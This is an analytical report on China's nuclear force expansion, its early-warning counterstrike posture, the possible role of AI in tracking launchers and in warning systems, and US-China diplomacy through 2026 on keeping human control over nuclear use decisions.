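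US allies are a harder problem. The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and formally accepting vulnerability could suggest that it would not risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Tokyo. Lee and Lee (2025) argue in *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States* that China's build-up already weakens trust in American protection and deepens fears of abandonment. Kurita Masahiro, of the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, has re-examined the theory of strategic stability, focusing on conflict below the nuclear level, where an ally near Taiwan would feel the effects.

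Ge's article gives US allies reason to worry. He writes that the United States never convinced its Cold War allies that it would sacrifice New York for Paris, and he counts the limits of American protection among the lessons of that period. He also doubts that American nuclear pressure will stop China from achieving what he calls complete national reunification with Taiwan. "Assured cooperation" could then mean that Washington stands aside. This could also hurt China, because South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if it stopped trusting the United States. For much the same reason, Niu recommends that Beijing discuss arms control with its neighbours.

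The last objection is that China wants more than the ability to retaliate. Kakihara (2026), in a paper for Harvard's programme on US-Japan relations, divides Chinese strategy into three phases that depend on China's relative power: minimum deterrence under inferiority, the pursuit of parity behind a nuclear shield, and "conditional nuclear superiority". If he is right, Chinese authors defend asymmetric stability because China is weak, and will stop defending it when China is stronger. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, argues from the American side that Beijing mainly wants recognition of its deterrent, and that Washington should not overreact.

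Niu reports the standard Chinese reply, which he heard from experts, that China could not disarm the United States even with 1,000 warheads in 2030 or 1,500 in 2035. That is almost certainly true, given the American submarines at sea. But China would not need to disarm the United States to use its nuclear force as cover for a conventional war. This is why Americans worry about China's warheads for the DF-26, a missile that cannot reach the American mainland, though China could also use them to retaliate against bases such as Guam. Niu suggests that China publish a regular white paper on its nuclear forces, state that its short-range missiles carry no nuclear warheads, and say that its new silos do not mean a move to launch on warning. These steps would ease the worry a little, but the last statement would be hard to reconcile with the PLA's interest in early-warning counterstrike.

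## How China may compensate: more weapons, faster launch and its own use of AI

The PLA has been building forces that could retaliate even if the United States makes none of the promises Chinese scholars are discussing. The table lists the PLA's main responses, some under way and some only possible, and the American capability each would offset. All of them would be useful even if the United States had no AI.

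| Response | What it offsets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Losses at every stage, from tracking to interception | Takes years, and the United States can build more too |
| About 320 new silos | Better tracking of mobile launchers | An enemy knows where they are |
| Mobile launchers and spare launch sites | Accurate strikes on known positions | Continuous tracking |
| Missiles that evade defences | Interception | No help if an attack destroys them on the ground |
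| Tunnels, camouflage and decoys | Tracking | Launchers have to come out to fire |
| Lasers and jamming against satellites | Tracking and targeting | Could look like the start of a larger attack |
| Early-warning counterstrike | Any strike China detects in time | False alarms |

### More warheads and new silos

Building more warheads is the simplest response because it makes up for losses whatever their cause. Zhang says the new warheads are based on designs that China completed before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996.

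China also needs plutonium to build more warheads. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that it has about 2.9 tonnes for weapons, enough for roughly 1,000 warheads at about three kilograms each. By some estimates, two new reactors in Fujian province could produce another 330 kilograms a year, enough for about 110 warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use, and at the start of 2026 it was unclear whether the first was generating electricity. Zhang thinks nuclear material limits the build-up less than people often assume.

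Better tracking gives an attacker little extra advantage against the new silos, but accurate warheads can still destroy them. In the model behind CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles would survive an American first strike, even if China filled all the new silos with armed missiles. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If the United States fired two warheads at each of 320 silos, and each had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, about three silos would survive. The attack would use more than a third of the deployed American force.

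CSIS concludes that the silos make an American attack harder but add little to China's second strike unless China can launch the missiles before the attack lands. Kristensen and colleagues hold that no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles. The two views are compatible because "some" could mean only two or three. That number might meet Wu's low standard for deterrence, but a planner worried about American interceptors would want far more.

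The silo force is also less ready than the number of silos suggests. The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than the Notebook does, but only 400 missiles for them. In early 2024, American intelligence reports described corruption in the Rocket Force and silo lids that did not work properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw camouflage structures over more than 30 silos at Yumen. They think crews were repairing or replacing the lids.

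### Mobility and concealment

China is also improving its mobile force. Kristensen and colleagues think seven brigades now operate the DF-31AG, whose launcher handles rough ground better than the older DF-31A's. If a launcher can leave the road, an attacker who loses sight of it has to search a wide area instead of just the roads. The Rocket Force also trains crews to do each other's jobs, so that a driver, for example, can launch the missile if others die.

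In May 2026, Reuters used satellite images to describe a network of military sites near the Hami silos (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa 2026, *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*). According to a summary on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, China has built more than 80 launch pads in the desert. The pads are connected to two octagonal complexes, about 140 and 230 kilometres south-west of the silos, with room for crews and large vehicles. Three experts thought the pads could serve mobile air defences, electronic warfare units or mobile intercontinental missiles, but nobody outside China has confirmed which.

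If the pads are for missiles, an attacker who did not know where a brigade's 12 launchers were would have to strike all 80 pads instead of just 12. The pads would therefore protect the launchers well against today's intermittent surveillance but poorly against the continuous tracking that Chinese writers fear. Experts also think fibre-optic cables may connect the pads to the complexes. Cables give off no radio signals to intercept, so an enemy would have one less clue for fusion software to combine with satellite images.

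Decoys would exploit automated detection's tendency to raise false alarms. If China put two convincing dummy launchers on the road for every real one, an attacker would need three times as many weapons. But the dummies would have to behave like real launchers, with escorts, radio traffic and believable routes, or software could learn to tell them apart after months of tracking.

### Missiles that evade defences

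China can put several warheads on one missile, which forces a defence to fire more interceptors. Some DF-5s can carry up to five, and the DF-41 may carry three. China has also tested a weapon designed to avoid American defences, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres in the atmosphere after leaving its rocket. In July 2021, it flew most of the way around the world and came close to its target, covering about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes, according to the Pentagon. A weapon that can approach from any direction could bypass radars and interceptors positioned for attacks over the North Pole.

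Such a weapon would do little for a missile already destroyed in its silo. Conversely, Zhao argues that if American missile defence were China's main worry, manoeuvring missiles, better decoys or launches from unexpected directions would be more cost-effective than hundreds of silos. Russia, which worries about the same defences, mostly took that route, although it had less reason to expand its arsenal, which was already large and limited by treaty.

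### Weapons against American satellites

China could also attack the sensors. In an October 2026 report, summarised in the Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) says the PLA already has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit, and that by the late 2020s it may have stronger ones, along with laser-like weapons in space. The PLA also routinely practises jamming satellite links. *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026), by the Indian news agency ANI, quotes the DIA's wider list of Chinese and Russian methods, from physical destruction to cyber operations. *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that China carried out a space test of its own a month after the United States disclosed that it had weapons in orbit.

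Attacking satellites would be an especially effective way for China to disrupt the tracking of its launchers. If China disabled every second satellite, the gap between passes over a road might double from five minutes to ten. The area where a launcher could be would then quadruple, from about 35 square kilometres to about 140.

The PLA is probably building these weapons more for a conflict over Taiwan than to protect China's nuclear forces. The DIA thinks the PLA sees them as a way to deter or prevent outside intervention in a regional conflict. The American satellites that track launchers also guide conventional forces, so attacking them would both hinder intervention and help protect China's launchers. Such an attack could also make Washington fear a nuclear strike, because a country preparing one would have the same reason to disable its opponent's satellites.

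The DIA counts more than 510 Chinese intelligence and reconnaissance satellites, over three times as many as in 2018. It says those in low orbit can image any spot on Earth within 30 minutes, though it has an interest in making rivals look capable. Chinese officers who use these satellites to follow American aircraft carriers have good reason to think that Americans could follow China's launchers, particularly if software searched the images.

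### How early-warning counterstrike works

The PLA began work on early-warning counterstrike well before the build-up. According to Defence24's *Launch on warning*, the Second Artillery Force, as the Rocket Force was then called, ordered more research on it in 2010. The Pentagon called it an aspiration in 2019, but in 2023 said China was putting it into practice. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) finds that China now has all three elements of a "rudimentary" version: sensors that can detect and track an attack, nuclear forces on alert, and a command chain that can decide in time.

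China has an estimated three to five early-warning satellites over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. Logan and Saunders count at least seven large warning radars that China has built at six sites since 2009. According to Chinese reports, the radars have a range of about 4,000 kilometres.

That range limits how long leaders would have to decide. A radar beside the Yumen silos would first detect a warhead from North Dakota about 11 minutes before it landed. If sending the order and launching took four minutes, leaders would have at most seven minutes to decide. Radar stations further north, such as Huanan in the north-east, might add a few more minutes. The satellites would detect the launch about 30 minutes before impact, so leaders who relied on them alone could have about 26 minutes. Waiting for the radars would make a launch on a false alarm less likely, but it would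 use up most of that time.

The Rocket Force keeps some units ready to fire. In late 2022 its newspaper began to describe peacetime duty in wartime language, with slogans such as "duty is battle". In an exercise in November 2021, instructors told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would kill them in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his crews to launch from where they were. Kristensen and colleagues note that the report of the exercise did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

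Less is known about the command chain than about the other two elements. A nuclear order reportedly has to come from both the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. Defence24 thinks it would be practically impossible to summon both within half an hour. Leaders might therefore approve a response in advance, and Defence24 sees a danger that nobody would stop it once it started. In its view, Xi matters most as the one person who could forbid a launch. The known alert sequence is somewhat reassuring, because even at high alert, base commanders may fire only after a formal order from the Commission.

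A working warning system would greatly strengthen the silo force. Suppose China had armed missiles in 100 silos and an attack would leave only three intact. If warning let China launch just 30 before impact, its retaliation would be about ten times larger. Better American tracking would not change this result. The system would be less useful against an attack on command links, which could block the launch order.

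Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of posture, because the same drills and sensors could help China disperse its forces and fire quickly after an attack begins. They also point out that the United States and Russia have long had similar silos and warning systems and call the arrangement stabilising. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is likely adopting early-warning counterstrike but does not know how much authority China would delegate or how much confirmation it would require.

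Chinese officials and officers have disagreed about whether launching on warning is consistent with no first use. The Academy of Military Sciences' 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* treats launching as permissible once China has established with certainty that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way. In 2019 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's top arms control official, said that launching on warning violated no first use and urged all nuclear powers to abandon the practice. The Academy's argument is reasonable if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already attacked, but if the warning is false, China will have started a nuclear war.

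### Safeguards against a false alarm

The American military requires two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack before a retaliatory launch, a rule called dual phenomenology. Because the two work on different physical principles, whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other. China has both kinds of sensor, but *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation article, concludes that China probably lacks such a rule.

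Part of their evidence is a review of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI, published in 2018. It found that Chinese authors worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The Chinese worry is understandable in a country with a small arsenal and few satellites, where a missed attack might be fatal. Richter and Tom also mention a Rocket Force research director who won praise for removing security checks that slowed command. They present the case as recent, but it is probably the one Defence24 dates to 2017. Both accounts seem to come from Logan and Saunders, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

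Defence24 adds that the Chinese term for dual phenomenology does not appear in CNKI, the country's main database of academic papers. This suggests that China may not have the rule, but a government would be unlikely to let researchers publish its launch procedures. Richter and Tom say they cannot judge with high confidence whether China has it.

Some Chinese authors discuss the danger of false alarms. The 2021 *PLA Daily* article on drone swarms also cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at the Tsinghua centre, wrote in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was criticising American policy, but his argument also applies to China.

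Most of the safeguards described in Chinese journals are technical. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Three other experts proposed combining several scans before reporting a target, because a real missile appears on successive scans along a plausible path and random noise usually does not.

Data fusion is more contentious. It can make a system faster, and more accurate when one sensor is noisy. But officers who see only the combined result may not know whether two sensors agreed or one outweighed the other. Suppose satellites raise five false alarms a year, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the radars make the same mistake at the same time. If both have to agree, a false warning gets through about once in 200 years. If fusion software wrongly lets a strong satellite signal override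 radars that detect nothing one time in 20, a false warning gets through about once every four years.

Engineers could avoid this by showing each sensor's result separately next to the combined one. Richter and Tom would take such separate assessments as a sign that China does have the rule, but they find little evidence of them so far.

China's strongest safeguard against a mistaken launch is probably that it now stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, so a false alarm on an ordinary day cannot lead to a large nuclear launch. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purge of the Rocket Force's leaders makes it unlikely that he would give the force warheads in normal times. This protection would disappear in a crisis, when crews would fit warheads to the missiles and leaders would already expect an attack. It would also disappear if China kept armed missiles in its silos, which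 a fast launch would require.

The small number of sensors adds to the danger, because losing one of only three satellites could leave much of the system blind. The same radars also serve missile defence and conventional operations, so an American attack on them in a war over Taiwan could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

### AI in China's own nuclear forces

The evidence for Chinese military AI is strongest in missile warning, but even there it is mostly research. According to Richter and Tom, engineers from units linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that fuses data from many sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster. The engineers work with real missile tests, so their design is more relevant than a purely academic one. Other PLA-affiliated authors used a neural network for the same task in papers from 2017 and 2018. None of these papers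 shows that a warning centre uses the software.

Some Chinese experts hope AI will screen out false alarms, which is reasonable for this kind of software because a missile's heat and flight path follow known physics.

The evidence on decision support is thinner, since a recommendation like Ding and Jiang's is weaker evidence than a design. The Rocket Force's reported research on getting past defences could lead to missiles that choose their own manoeuvres. These could respond to an interceptor their designers had not foreseen, but engineers would struggle to test this ability without an accurate copy of the American defence.

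AI could also improve concealment. A brigade could photograph its camouflage nets and dummy launchers from above and test them against a recognition program like the one it expects an enemy to use. Crews can predict satellite passes without AI, but software could help them schedule many launchers around hundreds of passes.

China's top leaders endorsed military AI in general terms on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body. The session covered military modernisation as a whole, with a lecture by an officer from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office. Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the armed forces to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Neither this English report nor Xinhua's longer Chinese one mentions nuclear weapons.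 The session is good evidence that AI is a priority for the whole PLA, but it provides no evidence that Xi wants AI in nuclear command.

Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions and better supervision of major projects to prevent corruption. The trouble with the silo lids suggests why, because a force that had that problem might also accept software that nobody had tested properly, and software flaws are harder to see from outside.

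### Hui Zhang: the same strategy against a new adversary

Zhang argues that the build-up follows a rule that has guided China's nuclear force since the 1960s, that it must be able to strike back at China's main adversary. Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, so the force did not have to be large. The DF-3 missile was intended for Soviet cities and American bases in Japan and the Philippines, and the DF-4 for Moscow and the American bomber base on Guam.

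After the border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union became China's main threat. Once China's nuclear force could strike Soviet cities, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient, and the country stopped building nuclear weapons and producing nuclear material. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which by then was close to being an ally. Zhang writes that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011. Leaders then set the scale of a new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, mainly because they worried that American counterforce and missile defences threatened the old one.

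This account explains why China built few nuclear weapons for decades and then many more, which a steady fear of American technology cannot explain alone. It also leads Zhang to predict that the size of the build-up will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States chooses to build. The pause in the 1980s supports him, because China stopped building when it thought it had enough. But stopping was easier then, because the Soviet Union was not building a new national missile defence and China was poor.

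### Tong Zhao: weapons as political weight

Zhao accepts that American weapons have influenced Chinese thinking, but he doubts they are the main cause of the build-up. American improvements have been gradual and fairly predictable, while China began three large silo fields almost at once. He also says the build-up surprised many Chinese nuclear experts. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos in 2021, senior Chinese specialists, including military ones, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. Many later told him privately that they still did not understand the military reason for the expansion.

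Zhao also found China's reaction to the discovery of the silos odd. State media dismissed them as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. Zhao writes that if American weapons were the main cause of the expansion, Beijing had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

Zhao offers a political explanation instead. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without nuclear weapons and satellites China could not have been called a major power with significant influence. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao wanted a missile force that matched the country's status, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of that status. Zhao thinks Xi expected growing tension with Washington and believed that a larger arsenal would make Americans accept a stable relationship. Xi also lifted earlier leaders' limits on the military's nuclear plans and listened less to the traditional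 experts. Zhao has since written that Beijing believed looking weak invited American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*.

Some of Zhao's evidence is weaker than it looks. China has always been secretive about its nuclear forces, so its silence over the silos may reflect habit. Zhao argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defence, but China may have built them to guard against a disarming strike, and he grants that they may be particularly helpful for that purpose. Experts who were not consulted may also have missed a military reason that officers with secret information found convincing. His strongest evidence is still China's restraint after 1983 and 2002, which suggests that American hardware alone does not explain the timing of the build-up.

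Zhang and Zhao both date China's nuclear buildup to Xi's rule or shortly before it, and both trace it to the leaders' view of the United States as hostile. They disagree about what would slow it. In Zhang's account, fewer American interceptors would reduce the number of warheads China needs, while in Zhao's, Beijing might keep building until it thought that Washington respected it. Neither view has been tested, because Golden Dome adds interceptors while the political relationship remains tense. In the later *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Zhao puts more stress on perception, arguing that widening gaps between how the two sides see each other increasingly shape the nuclear relationship.

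### Parity, coercion and Taiwan

Some American officials think China has bigger ambitions. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of US Strategic Command, called the build-up a "strategic breakout", and others have said that China wants to match or surpass the United States. Cheng, writing for the Center for Global Security Research at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds that China probably does not seek parity. In 2023 the same centre had suggested that the growth was part of Xi's plan for a "dominant position" in the world. Cheng does report that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* dropped the 2017 edition's references to limits on nuclear forces, a change in Chinese doctrine that supports a more worrying interpretation of the build-up.

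The evidence that China wants nuclear weapons for coercion is strongest for its regional weapons. The Pentagon says China has increased its DF-26 launchers from 18 in 2018 to 300, and is probably pursuing warheads with yields below ten kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. A low-yield warhead on a missile that cannot reach the American mainland adds little to retaliation against American cities. It would be more useful for deterring American nuclear use or intervention in a war over Taiwan. But most of the DF-26s probably carry conventional warheads, and Cheng thinks these weapons are partly meant to deter American low-yield weapons.

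China's nuclear buildup probably has several causes. Kristensen and colleagues list protection against a first strike, the need to overcome missile defences, national prestige, and the improving arsenals of Russia and India. The same silos would address all of these concerns, so a leader would not have had to choose between them.

### How much AI can explain

AI probably explains very little of the decision to build the silos. The PLA had been working on early-warning counterstrike since 2010, and if Zhang is right, leaders settled the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016. Chinese articles about AI and the second strike became more common only after the United States started Project Maven in April 2017. When construction began in March 2020, Chinese experts were still arguing about whether AI would matter for nuclear weapons at all, and Jia and Wang published their case that it would not.

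Chinese leaders may have worried about better American surveillance from the start and later described that worry in terms of AI. Even without AI, radar satellites, accurate warheads and interceptors could have justified the same silos. The number of warheads also does not show whether fear of AI drove the buildup, because a planner who feared tracking by ordinary satellites would want roughly as many extra warheads as one who feared tracking by AI.

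AI could more plausibly have influenced China's more recent decisions. Zhao describes a further acceleration of the buildup as relations worsened, and much of the work near Hami dates from the past six years. But the stockpile has not grown faster as Chinese analysts have expressed more alarm about AI. It grew by about 50 warheads a year between 2019 and the start of 2025, and by about 20 in 2025. These are outside estimates, and production can lag behind decisions by years, so the slowdown is only weak evidence against AI having influenced the buildup.

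China still has important choices to make, such as how many silos to fill. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that putting one warhead in each of the new northern silos would raise the intercontinental missile force from just over 400 warheads to about 600. If Chinese planners came to believe that AI could track mobile launchers, they would have good reason to fill those silos and rely on launching early, because the enemy already knows where the silos are and better tracking would add little to the threat against them. If fear of AI starts to shape the force, China will probably shift towards loaded silos and faster launch.

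## Human control, arms talks and the case for restraint

While the PLA prepares to launch faster, Chinese diplomats have been talking to the United States about AI and nuclear weapons. The two governments agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have agreed on little else in this field. China will not accept limits on its arsenal until the United States and Russia have cut theirs.

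### From Geneva to Lima

Xi and Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to set up government talks on AI, and officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre, gives a Chinese account of the talks. In it, Sun Chenghao writes that the Geneva meeting covered the risks of AI, global governance and issues of mutual concern, and that it made AI a standing item in official dialogue. The last claim is generous, because the collection's introduction describes the next agreement to hold such talks, two years later, as a resumption.

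On 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is not legally binding, and Chinese experts describe it in different ways. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes of control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", while Sun writes that the weapons must always be under human control. Sun's wording could cover more, such as software that picks a missile's target. Xiao's narrower wording is the safer guide to the promise, because American experts use it too.

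The United States, Britain and France had already made a much broader promise than the one in Lima. Shanahan points out that in a 2022 paper they told the United Nations they would keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This covers warning programs, which inform such decisions. But the paper does not mention AI. Washington later put the same idea into a draft declaration on responsible military AI, then left it out of the published version.

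Both sides gave up little by making the Lima promise, since neither had said it wanted a machine to order a launch. But it brought China into a joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons, a subject its government had hardly mentioned before.

### China's white paper and the United Nations

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 kept the language of human control but did not link it to nuclear weapons. Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University who also wrote for the Tsinghua collection, points to another passage, which groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as new frontiers of global governance where all countries, especially the major powers, should write the rules together. China had already asked major powers to be prudent and responsible with military AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

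Beijing wants these rules to come from the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, and later a Chinese one on helping countries build up their AI capabilities. Xiao calls the two resolutions a positive precedent. Neither deals with nuclear command, so they are little evidence of whether China would accept a binding rule in that area.

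### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi revived the official talks. After they met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would keep cooperating on AI, and in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to launch a government dialogue on it.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports an agreement on a new channel. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the Chinese statement said the two sides "can" continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Those terms fit hackers and terrorists better than an American agency searching for missiles.

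Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as naming the creation of AI communication channels among the main challenges, which suggests that much of the work remained. Trump and Xi had also rebuffed calls from American technology companies to slow AI development. Any restraint would therefore have to concern how armed forces use AI rather than its development.

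### Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first such meeting of the three countries' leaders. In the last of the four points in their joint text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other three points concern United Nations reform, refined oil supplies and the International Criminal Court.

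The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and the five major nuclear powers, including China, had already repeated it in January 2022. The promise of a three-way dialogue was newer, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders gave no time frame for it. The declaration does not mention AI.

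AP's *Trump meets with Putin and Xi in China* (2026) cites Chinese state television as saying that Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms to reduce misjudgements, a proposal that bears on false alarms. *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, from Shanghai's City News Service, adds that he warned mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict. The other two leaders did not include his proposal in the joint text.

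Trump and Xi also discussed AI in a separate meeting that day, though accounts of the meeting differ widely. According to the Chinese statement quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI permanently under human control. Xi's proposal was about AI in general.

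Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went much further on CNBC. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying the two leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

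If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement is broader than Lima, because it covers conventional war. It might also cover missile defence, where an interceptor in orbit would have only seconds to fire. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since a person who watches a machine and could stop it is arguably involved. Nobody has defined a major military action either. A Treasury secretary's remark in an interview is thin evidence of an agreement on military matters, especially when the Chinese statement does not record one.

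Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen* supports the more modest version. It found almost no mention of AI in accounts of the three-way meeting and no new agreement on rules. It also quotes Trump as opposing any global regulation of AI, while China prefers rules made at the United Nations. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

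### What a promise of human control leaves out

A launch order comes at the end of a long process. Shanahan lists five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. The Lima promise clearly covers deciding, but AI could take over much of the managing, planning and monitoring without breaking it.

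The table applies the narrow wording to the uses of AI that Chinese authors discuss.

| Use of AI | Would it break the Lima promise? | What might restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a launch with no person deciding | Yes | The Lima promise |
| Ranking a leader's options | No | The broader wording of 2022 |
| Judging whether a warning is real | No | The broader wording of 2022 |
| Tracking launchers and submarines | No | A promise not to track, which nobody could verify |
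| Guiding interceptors | No | A cap on interceptors |
| Breaking into a command network | No | A promise not to attack such networks |

The United States could therefore keep the promise and still carry out the disarming attack that Chinese planners fear, with software finding the targets and a president giving the order.

Shanahan shares part of this fear. He calls the use of AI to find and continuously monitor other countries' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

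Shanahan is equally worried about AI in systems outside nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more ordinary sensors and networks feed information into them. A leader may not know that AI shaped a briefing. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This rule would be easier to adopt than a treaty because each country could impose it on itself.

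He says there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Americans may see no contradiction, because AI would help commanders rather than replace them, but a Chinese reader could easily give more weight to the word "accelerate".

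Even where the promise of human control applies, time pressure can lead a person to approve what a machine has in effect decided. Sun says that a government must be able to demonstrate human control as well as assert it, though he does not explain how. A country could show visitors a console with an approval button, but that would not reveal how long an officer looks at the screen before pressing it.

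### Why China might refuse limits

The United States and Russia have had no treaty limiting their nuclear forces since New START expired in February 2026. Trump wants a replacement that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) says China has little reason to agree, because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Beijing has long maintained that both countries must first make substantial cuts. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, a goal that requires nothing of China in the near future.

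"Substantially" has no fixed meaning. If the United States halved its military stockpile to 1,850 warheads, it would still have about three times as many as China has now.

Fear of American AI gives China a further reason to refuse limits on its arsenal. The simplest response to better tracking is to build more warheads. If better tracking halved the number of Chinese warheads that would reach their targets, China could make up the loss by doubling its force, but a treaty that capped the force would prevent this.

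Even equal percentage cuts could hurt the smaller side. In the earlier example, China launched 27 of its 150 warheads after an attack, and about nine got past 44 American interceptors. If both countries cut their warheads by a third and the United States kept all 44 interceptors, it would have as many warheads per Chinese target as before, so the same share of China's warheads would survive. But China would launch only 18, and three or four would get through, about 60 per cent fewer than before.

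This is an argument for including missile defence in any agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. It also shows why a Chinese refusal can be reasonable and need not mean that Beijing wants parity.

Inspections are another difficulty. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, says in an article he wrote with Chinese and American experts that the openness needed to verify an agreement on military AI may create vulnerabilities and fears of espionage. Missile inspections carry the same risk, because inspectors who photographed Chinese launchers from every side would be collecting the labelled images that a recognition program needs. A country that relied on hiding its missiles would mind this more than one that trusted its hardened silos.

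Fear of AI cannot have caused China's refusal, however. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, citing the size of its arsenal, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt note. It gave the same reason when its experts still doubted that the United States could find its mobile missiles. AI may have made Chinese officials less willing to compromise, but they would probably have refused in Shenzhen anyway.

### Why China might want mutual limits

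The same fear could also lead China towards agreement. Qi's essay in the Tsinghua collection warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". It argues that AI that helps the stronger side detect and strike the other's deterrent makes a disarming attack "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker side, doubting that its weapons would survive, could then feel that it must use them or lose them. Americans would be the victims of a Chinese launch driven by that fear, so the United States also benefits if China feels secure.

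His main remedy for this danger is a no-first-use pledge, preferably a mutual one. A mutual pledge would be worth having because an American president would have renounced a nuclear disarming strike. But it would not forbid conventional attacks on Chinese launchers or tracking of any kind, and China could not verify it.

Sun suggests that China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, then extend it from nuclear weapons to other systems important for deterrence. Unofficial talks could first define those systems. Sun also proposes that experts divide nuclear operations into steps and look for the risks of AI in each. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks some uses may be beneficial.

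Dividing the process into steps would be progress, because both sides would have to say which of the five functions they mean. But Sun thinks nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, and he advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share before starting substantive military talks. His advice is probably realistic about the politics, but it would delay discussion of the subjects that China's fear depends on.

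### The unofficial channel between Brookings and Tsinghua

Many of these ideas come from a dialogue that Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have run since October 2019. By June 2026 it had met 14 times. Its members speak only for themselves, though the Tsinghua centre does research for China's foreign ministry. Qi says unofficial dialogues have had a tangible effect on policy, but he gives no example.

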